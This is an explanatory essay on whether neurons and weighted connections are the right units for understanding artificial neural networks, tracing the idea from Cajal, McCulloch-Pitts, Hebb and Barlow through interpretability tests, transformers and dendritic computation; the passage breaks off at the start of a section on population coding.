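# Is a network of neurons and connections the right way to understand how neural networks compute?

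## What is the neuron-and-connection picture, and what would make it right?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps until the function gives good answers on a set of examples, such as the right label for a photograph or a likely next word for a sentence. These networks run chatbots, translation services and image recognition. Most introductions draw them as columns of dots joined by lines. The dots represent neurons, the lines represent connections, and a signal enters on one side and leaves on the other.

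The drawing usually comes with the view that each neuron has its own job, and that explaining the network means finding out what the neurons respond to and tracing the connections among them. This is the neuron-and-connection picture, which started as a set of hypotheses about neurons in the brain. Whether it suits trained artificial networks is an open question in interpretability, the field that studies how such networks produce their outputs.

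A single neuron does very little. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f:

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the bias, and w·x the sum of each input times its weight. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87, which the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, turns into 0.70. A simpler and very common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of f is the neuron's activation.

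Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer's weights form a matrix, a table of numbers with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Training fixes the weights and biases (together, the parameters), while the activations vary with the network's input. A layer of a hundred neurons produces a hundred activations, which together specify a point in a hundred-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

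### One small network described three ways

The standard teaching example is exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single neuron of the simplest type, which only checks whether its weighted sum passes a threshold, can compute it. The four possible inputs form the corners of a square when plotted, and the two that need the answer 1 are diagonally opposite. A threshold on a weighted sum divides the square along a straight line, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) show in *Deep Feedforward Networks* that the best purely linear model outputs 0.5 for every input.

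Two neurons in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, are enough to solve the problem. Goodfellow and his co-authors use these:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As dots and lines, the network has five dots and six lines, with a weight on each line and a bias on one of the dots:

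```
x1 --(+1)--> h1        x1 --(+1)--> h2
x2 --(+1)--> h1        x2 --(+1)--> h2    (bias of h2: -1)

h1 --(+1)--> y         h2 --(-2)--> y
```

The same network is also two matrices and a list of biases, combined as y = V·ReLU(W·x + b):

```
W = [ 1  1 ]      b = [  0 ]      V = [ 1  -2 ]
    [ 1  1 ]          [ -1 ]
```

And it is the sentence "exactly one input is on".

All three descriptions are true. The drawing and the matrices hold the same information. Goodfellow and colleagues draw this network in two ways, once with a node for every neuron and once with a single node for each layer. They point out that one can think of a layer as many neurons working side by side, each producing one number, or as one function that turns a list of numbers into another list. Both views describe the same arithmetic, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

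The sentence is much shorter than the matrices, but it covers less. It applies only to inputs that are on or off, so it doesn't give an output when both inputs are 0.5, whereas the matrices give 1. The sentence also fits networks that work differently. For example, the network h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = h1 + h2 also computes exclusive-or, but it compares its inputs, while the first network counts them. When both inputs are 0.5, this network outputs 0.

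A further description, in between, follows the neurons. In the first network, h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 equals 1 only when both are, and the output is the count, minus 2 in that one case. The neuron-and-connection picture is at its best here because every neuron's job can be described in half a sentence. But the weights came from a textbook, not from training. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that in practice training would "usually not find clean, easily understood, integer-valued solutions" like this one.

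### What a dots-and-lines drawing of a transformer leaves out

The networks behind today's chatbots are mostly transformers, and a transformer has parts that the small example lacks. It first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, or vector. That vector is the starting point of the residual stream, a running sum kept separately at each position in the text. Every later layer reads from the sum and adds its own result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write one layer as two additions, leaving aside a step that rescales the numbers:

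h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. In its classic form, this layer consists of a matrix, a nonlinear function and another matrix, much like the exclusive-or network but far larger. It processes each position separately. A transformer's neurons, in the classical sense, are in this layer.

The first addition comes from attention heads, which move information from one position to another. At every position, a head computes three vectors, called the "query", the "key" and the "value". It scores each pair of positions by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, and converts the scores into fractions that add up to one. It then weights the values from the other positions by these fractions and adds their sum to the residual stream. In "Mary closed the door because she was cold", a head might move information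 from "Mary" to "she".

A drawing of neurons and weighted connections describes the MLP layer well but the rest of the network badly. In the exclusive-or network, the line from x1 to h1 has a strength of 1 whatever the input. But the links an attention head makes between positions have no fixed strength, because the head computes them afresh for each text by multiplying activations with other activations, which a weighted sum of inputs does not do. In the essay *A Neural Network*, Douglas Orr (2023) observes that with attention the number of hidden units also depends on the length of the input, so "some gymnastics are needed" to fit attention into the neural metaphor. He would rather start from a composition of differentiable functions, which are smooth enough for training to work out which way to adjust each parameter.

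The residual stream raises a different difficulty. One could draw a dot for each number in it, but these dots would not be neurons, since no nonlinear function acts on the numbers one at a time. The choice of dots would also be arbitrary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The usual diagram also leaves out connections that exist in effect. Because layers only add to the stream, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a much later one gives a direct link between them, which Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights". Many neurons have to share the stream's dimensions to communicate this way. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as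 the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their outputs.

Newer designs fit the drawing even less well. Meta's Llama 3 uses gated MLP layers, which multiply two sets of intermediate results, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many MLP blocks. These designs can still be drawn exactly by adding kinds of node that multiply, normalise and choose between blocks. Engineers call the result a computational graph, and it no longer shows only neurons joined by weighted connections.

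Even a correct diagram can suggest things that are not in the mathematics. *A Shallow Perspective on Deep Neural Nets* (2026) redraws a network with a residual stream so that its blocks sit side by side instead of in a stack. The computation is the same, but the network now looks shallow because each block has a path from input to output that passes through no other block.

### How researchers read such diagrams

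Specialists rarely draw every neuron. The diagrams in their papers show blocks, arrows and labels, with a few circles standing in for vectors, and readers disagree about what these mean. For *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020) interviewed twelve people who work with neural networks and showed them six diagrams from recent conference papers. Ten of them commented on whether a row of four circles meant a vector with four entries. Two thought it did ("If you have four, it means you have four"), five thought the number of circles meant nothing, and three were unsure or would have checked the text. Eight of the twelve named understanding how the system works among their most important reasons for reading a diagram. They agreed only slightly on the full list of reasons, with a score of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0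 is what chance would give. The study was small, and the participants saw the diagrams without the accompanying papers, which must account for some of the confusion.

Published figures do mislead in this way. *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) gives the example of a conference diagram in which three circles stand for as many vectors as the sentence has words. The paper also lists what such diagrams commonly leave out, including the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the procedure for reducing it. It notes that the field has no standard notation like the one electrical engineers have for circuits.

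A diagram of a network's architecture also omits something more important for explanation, the values of the weights, which contain everything the network has learned. The diagram therefore looks the same before and after training. Adding the weights would not be useful because there are too many to read. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has about 175 billion, and reading them out at one per second would take more than five thousand years.

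### Three claims and five tests

People who defend or attack the neuron-and-connection picture may mean any of three claims. The first is that it describes the arithmetic exactly. This is true by construction for a simple network, and true for a transformer once the drawing includes the extra kinds of node. The second is that the picture helps people build networks, which it has done. Orr credits the comparison with the brain for motivating nonlinear functions and the push towards very large scale, although most recent improvements did not come from making artificial neurons more lifelike. The third is that neurons and connections are the right terms for explaining what a trained network does. Only this claim is in dispute, and the other two do not settle it. A program's machine instructions are exact, and the computer cannot run the program without them, but a programmer who wants to know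 what the program does would much rather have the source code. Elhage and colleagues likewise describe their work on transformers as recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

Researchers have to choose which units to describe a network in before they can analyze it, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) says the analysis is "doomed" if they choose wrongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) allows a unit to be any single number that depends on the network's input, with an individual neuron as the simplest case. Researchers can also reject neurons as the units and still describe the network as a graph. Much current work looks for circuits, which Barez and colleagues define as parts of the computational graph whose nodes may be attention heads, MLP layers or learned "features", which are properties of the input that the network represents.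 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats the various approaches as compatible accounts of the same computation at different scales.

We still need a standard for judging whether one account is better than another. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) build one from the philosophy of science. They require an explanation of a network to be causal and falsifiable. Among explanations that qualify, they give most weight to simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to adjust after the fact. Five practical tests cover most of these criteria, and the exclusive-or network is small enough to try them on.

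The first is whether the description matches what happens when someone changes the parts. The usual experiment is ablation, which means removing a part, or fixing it at its average value, and watching the output. Setting h2 to zero changes the four outputs from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 2. The neuron-level account predicts this exactly, because without the correction for "both on", only the count remains. The description "exactly one input is on" doesn't predict the change. The result also depends on the method of ablation. Fixing h2 at 0.25, its average over the four inputs, gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so all four answers are wrong. In large networks, other parts may also make up for the missing one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

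Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three ways to measure an explanation's length: counting the things it mentions, counting the bits needed to write it down, and finding the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. For instance, counting the things mentioned gives a very complicated part the same weight as a very simple one.

A person also has to be able to follow the description, however short or exact it is. Elhage and colleagues rewrite attention by multiplying together matrices that software keeps separate. They say running a model this way would be very inefficient, but the rewritten form shows which information an attention head moves and where. They expect that the most readable form of a computation will usually differ from the fastest one.

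A good description should predict cases that nobody used to develop it. The two exclusive-or networks give the same outputs for all four ordinary inputs. Someone who knows that one counts and the other compares can predict that their outputs will differ when both inputs are 0.5.

Finally, the description should allow deliberate edits. Anyone who knows what h2 is for can change its outgoing weight from −2 to −1, and the network then outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, which is ordinary "or". Such edits succeed less often in large models. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a mechanism, and even confirming it by experiment, does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

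A description can do better on some of the five tests than on others. The complete list of weights predicts the result of every ablation and every new input, but at the scale of GPT-3 nobody can read it. Different descriptions can also pass some of the same tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall that two research teams studying networks trained on the same algorithmic task proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, though each explanation looked valid.

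## Which ideas about biological neurons did the picture come from?

The neuron-and-connection picture combines several hypotheses about the brain, the oldest of which is that nerve cells are separate from one another. In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi discovered a silver stain that blackens nerve cells and their branches. Under the microscope the branches looked like a mesh, and Golgi concluded that they joined into one continuous net. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal began using the same stain in 1887, and in 1888 he reported that the nerve cells in the brains of birds were separate. The two men continued to disagree after sharing a Nobel Prize in 1906. Electron microscopes proved Cajal right in the 1950s.

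Cajal's view became the neuron doctrine, which holds that the brain consists of separate cells that influence one another at points of contact called synapses. Anatomists added that signals normally travel through a biological neuron in one direction, in through short branches (dendrites) and out along a fibre (the axon). The drawing's dots, lines and arrowheads come from these ideas. A drawing of Golgi's net would have had only lines. The doctrine has exceptions, since some cells connect through channels that let molecules pass directly between them. It also leaves the main question open, because we can know where each cell begins and ends without knowing what it contributes to a thought.

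### Biological neurons as true or false statements

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed an answer in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. A biological neuron either fires an electrical pulse or doesn't, so they treated its firing as a statement that is either true or false. The statement is that whatever it takes to excite the cell has just happened. They made five assumptions:

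1. A biological neuron fires completely or not at all.
2. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment, whatever it did before.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. One active inhibitory synapse prevents the cell from firing.
5. The structure of the net never changes.

Time then moves in steps of one synaptic delay, and simple logic gates follow. If A(t) means "A fires at step t", two of them are:

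```
A and B:       C(t) = A(t-1) and B(t-1)
               (C needs two active synapses; A and B supply one each)

A and not B:   C(t) = A(t-1) and not B(t-1)
               (C needs one active synapse; A excites it, B inhibits it)
```

A plain NOT gate is harder to build because it has to fire when its input is silent, and a McCulloch–Pitts neuron fires only if something excites it. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a net without loops cannot compute any statement that is true when all its inputs are false. The "A and not B" gate can serve as a NOT gate if A never stops firing, since C then fires exactly when B does not. A loop can supply such an A, because a cell that excites itself keeps firing once something starts it. Exclusive-or is false when both inputs are off, so it needs no loop. One neuron computes "A and not B", another computes "B and not A", and a third fires if either of them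 does. The input-comparing exclusive-or network in the previous section uses the same plan.

McCulloch and Pitts used an illusion as their worked example. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, while one that stays there feels only cold. They first stated when each neuron must fire. The "heat" neuron must fire if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" neuron must fire if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They then turned these statements into a net of four neurons driven by the two receptors. Because they built the net from verbal descriptions, each neuron's job can be described in a phrase, such as detecting that the cold has stopped. They added that other assumptions about the receptors would lead to different nets that produce the same illusion.

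In general, every net without loops is equivalent to a logical expression about its recent inputs, and every such expression has an equivalent net, except those that must be true when all inputs are silent. Loops allow a net to depend on events from indefinitely far in the past. With a tape to read and write on, the nets can compute exactly the same things as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

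McCulloch and Pitts drew a much stronger conclusion for psychology. If mental life has smallest units, which they called "psychons", then a psychon "can be no less than the activity of a single neuron". Their theorems don't establish this. They show that nets of idealised cells can carry out logic, but also that endlessly many different nets carry out the same logic, so matching an animal's behaviour doesn't identify the net in its head. After showing that a fixed net can imitate one that learns, McCulloch and Pitts did caution that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

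The McCulloch-Pitts neuron also differs from the neurons in today's networks. In a modern neuron, inhibition only subtracts from the total, whereas in the 1943 model a single active inhibitory input stops the neuron from firing. McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets with either kind of inhibition can compute the same things, apart from timing. A more important difference is that the 1943 model has no learning, and its neurons have no graded weights for training to adjust. They did consider a silent synapse that starts working if its signal arrives while the receiving cell is firing, but they then replaced every such synapse with a loop in an unchanging net.

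### Connections that learn

The psychologist Donald Hebb made changing connections central in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that when one biological neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Later modellers often wrote this as

Δw = η·x·y

where Δw is the change in the weight, x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving cells, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Hebb also described what would form as a result. Cells that often fire together would become a "cell assembly", a group able to keep itself active for a while after the stimulus has gone. For Hebb an idea corresponded to the activity of an assembly, and one biological neuron could belong to several. Connections therefore became more important in Hebb's theory than in the 1943 paper, and the single cell became less so.

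In 1958 another psychologist, Frank Rosenblatt, introduced the perceptron, a network that learns to sort patterns from examples. *Introduction to 'Blueprints for Intelligence'*, Schmitt's history of diagrams in AI research, describes the physical version as a room-sized machine with a "retina" of 400 points and a jumble of wires. Rosenblatt considered the perceptron primarily a "brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". Signals ran from the retina through fixed connections to intermediate units, and from there through adjustable connections to the output.

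The learning rule changes an output unit's weights and bias only when the unit gives a wrong answer. The unit gives 1 if its weighted sum plus bias is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If it gives 0 when the answer should be 1, the rule adds the inputs to the weights and 1 to the bias. If it gives 1 when the answer should be 0, the rule subtracts the same amounts. Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or". Its weights and bias start at zero, and it receives the inputs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). Its first mistake is on (0,1), which changes the weights to 0 and 1 and the bias to 1. Three more corrections over the next two passes bring it to weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of 0, which give the right answer for all four inputs. The rule always finds suitable weights if they exist, but Minsky and Papert pointed out that none exist for exclusive-or.

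McCulloch and Pitts started with a sentence and built a neuron to match it. In a network that learns, training adjusts each unit's weights in response to past mistakes, and the network can work without anyone knowing what those weights mean. Researchers therefore have to examine a trained unit to find out whether its job can be described in a sentence.

### A fibre that responds to bugs

Researchers were already looking at biological neurons in this way. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. Each fibre is the axon of one neuron in the retina. Earlier experimenters had mostly tested such cells with small spots of light. The MIT group wanted to show the frog things it would eat or flee from, so they placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches wide in front of its eye and used magnets to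 move objects around the hemisphere's inner surface.

They found four main kinds of fibre, which respond to sharp edges, to small dark objects with curved outlines, to moving edges, and to dimming. The brightness of the scene barely affects any of them. The area a fibre covers ranges from about 2 degrees of the visual field for the sharp-edge fibres to about 15 for the dimming fibres. In the frog's brain each kind ends in its own layer, and each layer contains a complete map of the retina. When the researchers cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months, the fibres grew back into the right layers.

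The researchers were most interested in the fibres that respond to small dark objects, which they were tempted to call "bug perceivers". Such a fibre responds when an object 3 degrees wide or less enters its area, and it keeps responding if the object stops there. If the light goes off for a tenth of a second, the response ends and does not resume when the light returns. The fibre responds to the corner of a large dark shape but not to its straight edge. When the researchers waved a large colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together.

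The photograph test rules out many simpler explanations, such as a response to any movement or any dark spot. But the experiment shows only what excites the fibre. Lettvin and colleagues named each kind of fibre after what excites it most, and they did not block the fibres to see whether the frog would stop catching flies. They reported fibres that fell between the edge and bug kinds, and they limited their interpretation to the frog. They also expected cells further into the brain to combine all four maps, giving each point in the scene a "fourfold signature", of which the bug fibre would supply only part.

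Horace Barlow, who had studied the same cells, recalls in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that at first neither he nor Keffer Hartline, another pioneer of such recordings, believed much of what Lettvin and colleagues claimed. Lettvin and colleagues thank Oliver Selfridge, whose experiments with mechanical pattern recognisers "helped drive us to this work". Selfridge's program Pandemonium, which learned to turn Morse code into text, was made up of "demons". Schmitt says each demon was responsible for one letter and shouted to a "decision demon" when that letter came up.

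### Barlow's doctrine and the grandmother cell

In 1972 Barlow turned findings of this kind into a general theory. *Single Units and Sensation* has the subtitle "A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?" and contains five "speculative dogmas":

- To understand how the nervous system works, one has to look at how cells interact, and anything larger or smaller is the wrong level.
- The senses represent the world as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible.
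- Each sensory cell has a "trigger feature", and development and experience match these features to patterns that recur in the input.
- A perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level cells out of a very large number, and each of those cells stands for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
- The faster such a cell fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

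Cajal had argued for the anatomists' doctrine that biological neurons are separate cells. Barlow's doctrine makes the much stronger claim that they are also the right units for explaining perception. Many people still read artificial networks the way his last two dogmas describe, with "has a higher activation" in place of "fires faster". They give each neuron a label and treat its activation as a measure of how strongly the label applies. These labels depend on the dogma that few cells are active at a time, because if half the cells fired at once, no small set of labels would describe what the animal sees.

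The extreme version of this idea is a cell that represents a single person. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a story Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh, in a caricature or upside down, and removes all of them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is and remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but he can't remember his own mother or who cooked the blintzes. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

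Lettvin didn't know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed the same thing in 1967. Konorski called such cells "gnostic" neurons and predicted that they would form separate areas for categories such as faces, places and emotional expressions. He had three reasons. Recordings in cats had shown that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more specific shapes. Monkeys with damage to part of the temporal lobe had trouble telling objects apart by sight. Some people with brain injuries lose the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces. Gross and his colleagues then found cells in the same part of the temporal lobe in monkeys that respond selectively to hands and faces, which Konorski took as confirmation.

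These cells are less specific than the story requires. According to Gross, even the most selective face cells usually respond to other faces too, though more weakly, so a particular face may correspond to a pattern across a group of them. Researchers found little good evidence of similar cells for fruit or branches, which also matter to monkeys. Barlow himself rejected the idea of one cell per percept, because a percept has too many aspects for one cell to represent. He preferred a small number of cells, which he called "cardinal" cells because there are more cardinals than popes, and William James had imagined that consciousness might be attached to a single "pontifical" cell.

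Lettvin's joke describes an ablation experiment, and real evidence of that kind is scarce. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) cites recordings from monkeys in which some cells were finely tuned to particular categories. Leaving those cells out of the analysis did not affect how well the categories could be told apart. The paper adds that there are no reported cases of a person losing the ability to recognise just one very familiar object. Neither point is decisive. Leaving a cell out of an analysis isn't the same as removing it from a brain, and Gross notes that many cells might respond to the same grandmother, so losing one or two would make no difference. To cause such a selective loss, brain damage would have to hit all of them and spare their neighbours. Still, the recordings show that the finely tuned cells were not the only ones carrying information about the categories.

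The hypothesis also became unclear. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, observes that researchers never settled whether a grandmother cell responds to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether it responds only to seeing her or also to, say, the smell of her cooking. Barwich considers the idea a useful failure. It lasted partly because researchers had little to replace it with, and Barwich quotes vision researchers who doubted that such a cell existed but had "no good alternative to offer".

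### Cells that respond to one person

The best-known evidence for neurons with very specific responses came from humans. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. For the pictures that produced a response, the researchers later showed three to eight different views of the same person or thing. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a human face.

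In 21 sessions they recorded 993 "units", of which 343 were single biological neurons and 650 were mixtures of several neurons that the electrode could not separate.

| | Units |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 |
| Responded consistently to one subject across different pictures | 51 |
| of these: to a person | 38 |
| to a building | 6 |
| to an animal | 5 |
| to an object | 2 |

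A unit counted as consistent only if its firing separated the pictures of its subject from all the others better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen sets. One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures in the session, including those of her with Brad Pitt. It fired about five times shortly after each of those seven pictures appeared, and almost never otherwise. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. Eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a name as well as to pictures, which no visual feature of the pictures can explain. Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the opera house, so the response matched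 what the patient believed the picture showed.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly did not claim that one cell codes for one thing, though newspapers and textbooks often present this as the discovery of the grandmother cell. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects. The researchers could also show each patient only a tiny share of the people and things the patient knew, and they argued that finding a picture that worked so quickly suggests each cell responds to other things too. Rough arithmetic supports them. If each unit responded to just one of 10,000 familiar people and things, a hundred pictures would include the right one for about one unit in a hundred. They found a consistent response in about one in twenty. The comparison is loose, because many units combine signals from several cells and the researchers chose pictures with the patient in mind.

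These cells may not be needed to recognise anyone, either. The same paper notes that people who have lost parts of this region on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive images. It suggests that the cells help turn what a person sees into long-term memories. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, argue from later recordings that the activity of cells in this region mostly lacks sensory detail, and that a full memory combines it with the activity of cells elsewhere in the brain. These "concept cells", as many researchers now call them, show that some biological neurons respond to very abstract things, as Barlow expected, but they come from one region and make up a small share of the cells recorded there.

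### How the drawing reached machine learning

The history of the drawing only partly follows that of the theories. According to Schmitt, McCulloch's daughter Taffy, then about 17, sketched the figures for the 1943 paper at the family's kitchen table. She drew each cell as a small triangle, like those in Cajal's drawings of brain tissue. Some of the lines end in small bulbs on the next cell, and others loop around its tip to show inhibition. Rosenblatt's figures for the perceptron kept some of this anatomy but show the retina as a square.

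The version of the picture that most people know today spread with connectionism, a movement that explained thinking with networks of simple units. Its central text was *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published in 1986. The books popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in a network with hidden layers contributes to the error, and so how training should change it. Their figures show circles joined by lines, including a small exclusive-or network with the weights written beside the lines. Connectionists kept Cajal's separate units and Hebb's changing connections, but many dropped the idea that each unit stands for one thing and preferred to spread a concept over many units. Both kinds of network are drawn with the same circles and lines, so the drawing doesn't show which kind it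 represents.

As networks grew, neurons disappeared from the figures. In Schmitt's collection, early diagrams show every neuron, later ones show a few neurons and an ellipsis for the rest, and still later ones show each layer as a box labelled with its dimensions. A box marked 32×32 stands for 1,024 neurons. The published diagram of AlexNet, the image classifier that brought deep learning to wide attention in 2012, consists of nested boxes. More recent diagrams look like engineering flowcharts, and the word "neural" is almost the only reminder of brain cells in them.

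## Is the single neuron the right unit for understanding brains?

According to Barlow's doctrine, the single cell, and nothing larger or smaller, is the right level for explaining perception. Neuroscientists have since challenged this view, arguing that the cell may be too large a unit and also too small. Work on dendrites suggests that one biological neuron can perform the computation of a small network, and recordings from hundreds of cells at once suggest that much of the information lies in patterns across them.

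### Computation inside one cell

McCulloch and Pitts treated a biological neuron as a point where all its inputs meet, and artificial neurons still work this way. A pyramidal cell, the main type of cell in the mammalian forebrain, receives thousands of inputs spread over a tree of dendrites. Channels in these branches strengthen or weaken signals before they reach the cell body.

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus in detail and activated dozens of its synapses at a time. A short formula predicted how fast the cell fired:

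y = g(a1·s(n1) + a2·s(n2) + ...)

Here n1 is the total input to the first of the cell's several dozen thin end branches, s is a sigmoid, a1 is the strength of that branch's effect on the cell body, and g is a final threshold function. The formula describes a network with one hidden layer, in which the hidden units are branches instead of neurons. In such a cell, moving a synapse from one branch to another can change the output even if the synapse's strength stays the same, which cannot happen in a point neuron. The formula covers average firing rates, not the timing of individual pulses. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* extends the two-stage account to basket cells, which inhibit their neighbours.

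Some human neurons may be able to compute exclusive-or without a hidden layer. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports electrical pulses in dendrites that are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and shrink as the input grows. A response that rises and then falls is enough for exclusive-or. If f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 0, then f(x1 + x2) is the exclusive-or of two binary inputs, computed from a single weighted sum. Minsky and Papert's proof still holds, because it concerns units that only check whether a sum passes a threshold.

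The pulses were recorded in brain tissue removed from epilepsy patients, but the exclusive-or result came from a computer model of the cell, according to Poirazi's laboratory, which took part in the study. In that model, according to a 2025 review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the apical dendrites compute exclusive-or, the cell body computes "or", and the basal and tuft dendrites compute "and". Matthew Larkum, one of the study's authors, cautioned in a news item from ECN Berlin that researchers know almost nothing about these dendrites in other species, or about how they behave when the whole brain is active.

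Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested whether the effect holds in messier conditions. They simulated three human cells of different shapes and gave each one two groups of synapses that received pulses at random times. Either group alone made the cell fire, but both together held the dendrite at a steady high voltage, which prevented further dendritic pulses. This worked whether the synapses shared one branch or were spread over several, but it failed when they all became active at once. The simulations use the 2020 model's description of the dendritic pulse, so they test how robust that model is and don't add evidence that living cells compute exclusive-or.

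### How large a network does it take to imitate a cell?

Another way to measure a cell's complexity is to train artificial networks to copy it. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated several kinds of cell and looked for a network that could predict each cell's voltage, and where possible its pulses, to the millisecond.

| Simulated cell | Network that gave a good fit |
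|---|---|
| Simple point neuron | one hidden unit |
| One dendritic branch with nine synapses | one hidden layer of 4 units |
| Rat cortical cell without NMDA receptors | one hidden layer of 128 units |
| The same rat cell, complete | seven layers of 128 channels |

NMDA receptors are channels at synapses that let more current through when the surrounding stretch of dendrite is already active, so the effect of one synapse depends on its neighbours. They also stay open long enough to combine inputs over tens of milliseconds. Removing them from the simulated cell reduced the network needed to imitate it from seven layers to one, so most of the extra depth comes from these receptors. A single unit still could not imitate the simplified cell. The journal version (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers for the complete cell.

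The network's depth is an upper limit, as Beniaguev and colleagues stress, because a smaller network might do equally well and training might have missed it. The depth also depends on how close a fit is required. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that Beniaguev and colleagues' results were already near their best with four layers. A summary from their own research centre, ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, puts the equivalent at around 600 to 900 point neurons and leaves open how much of this capacity the brain uses. The cell also could not learn everything a seven-layer network can, because only the weights in the first layer correspond to synapses, which can change with experience. The other weights represent fixed properties of the cell.

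Dendrites therefore weaken one half of Barlow's claim, that nothing smaller than a cell matters. They are a weaker objection to treating the cell as a unit in a larger network. A pyramidal cell still sends a single train of pulses down its axon, however complicated its internal processing, so a network diagram could still show each cell as a dot joined to others by lines, with a longer formula for each dot.

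### Patterns across many cells

The challenge from above is more fundamental because it concerns what a cell's output means. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) gives two reasons why neuroscientists began to study whole populations. New electrodes can record hundreds or thousands of cells at once, and many cells in the higher areas of the brain proved hard to label. Such a cell may respond to a combination of what the animal sees, what it remembers and what it is about to do, and the combination can change within seconds. This is called mixed selectivity.

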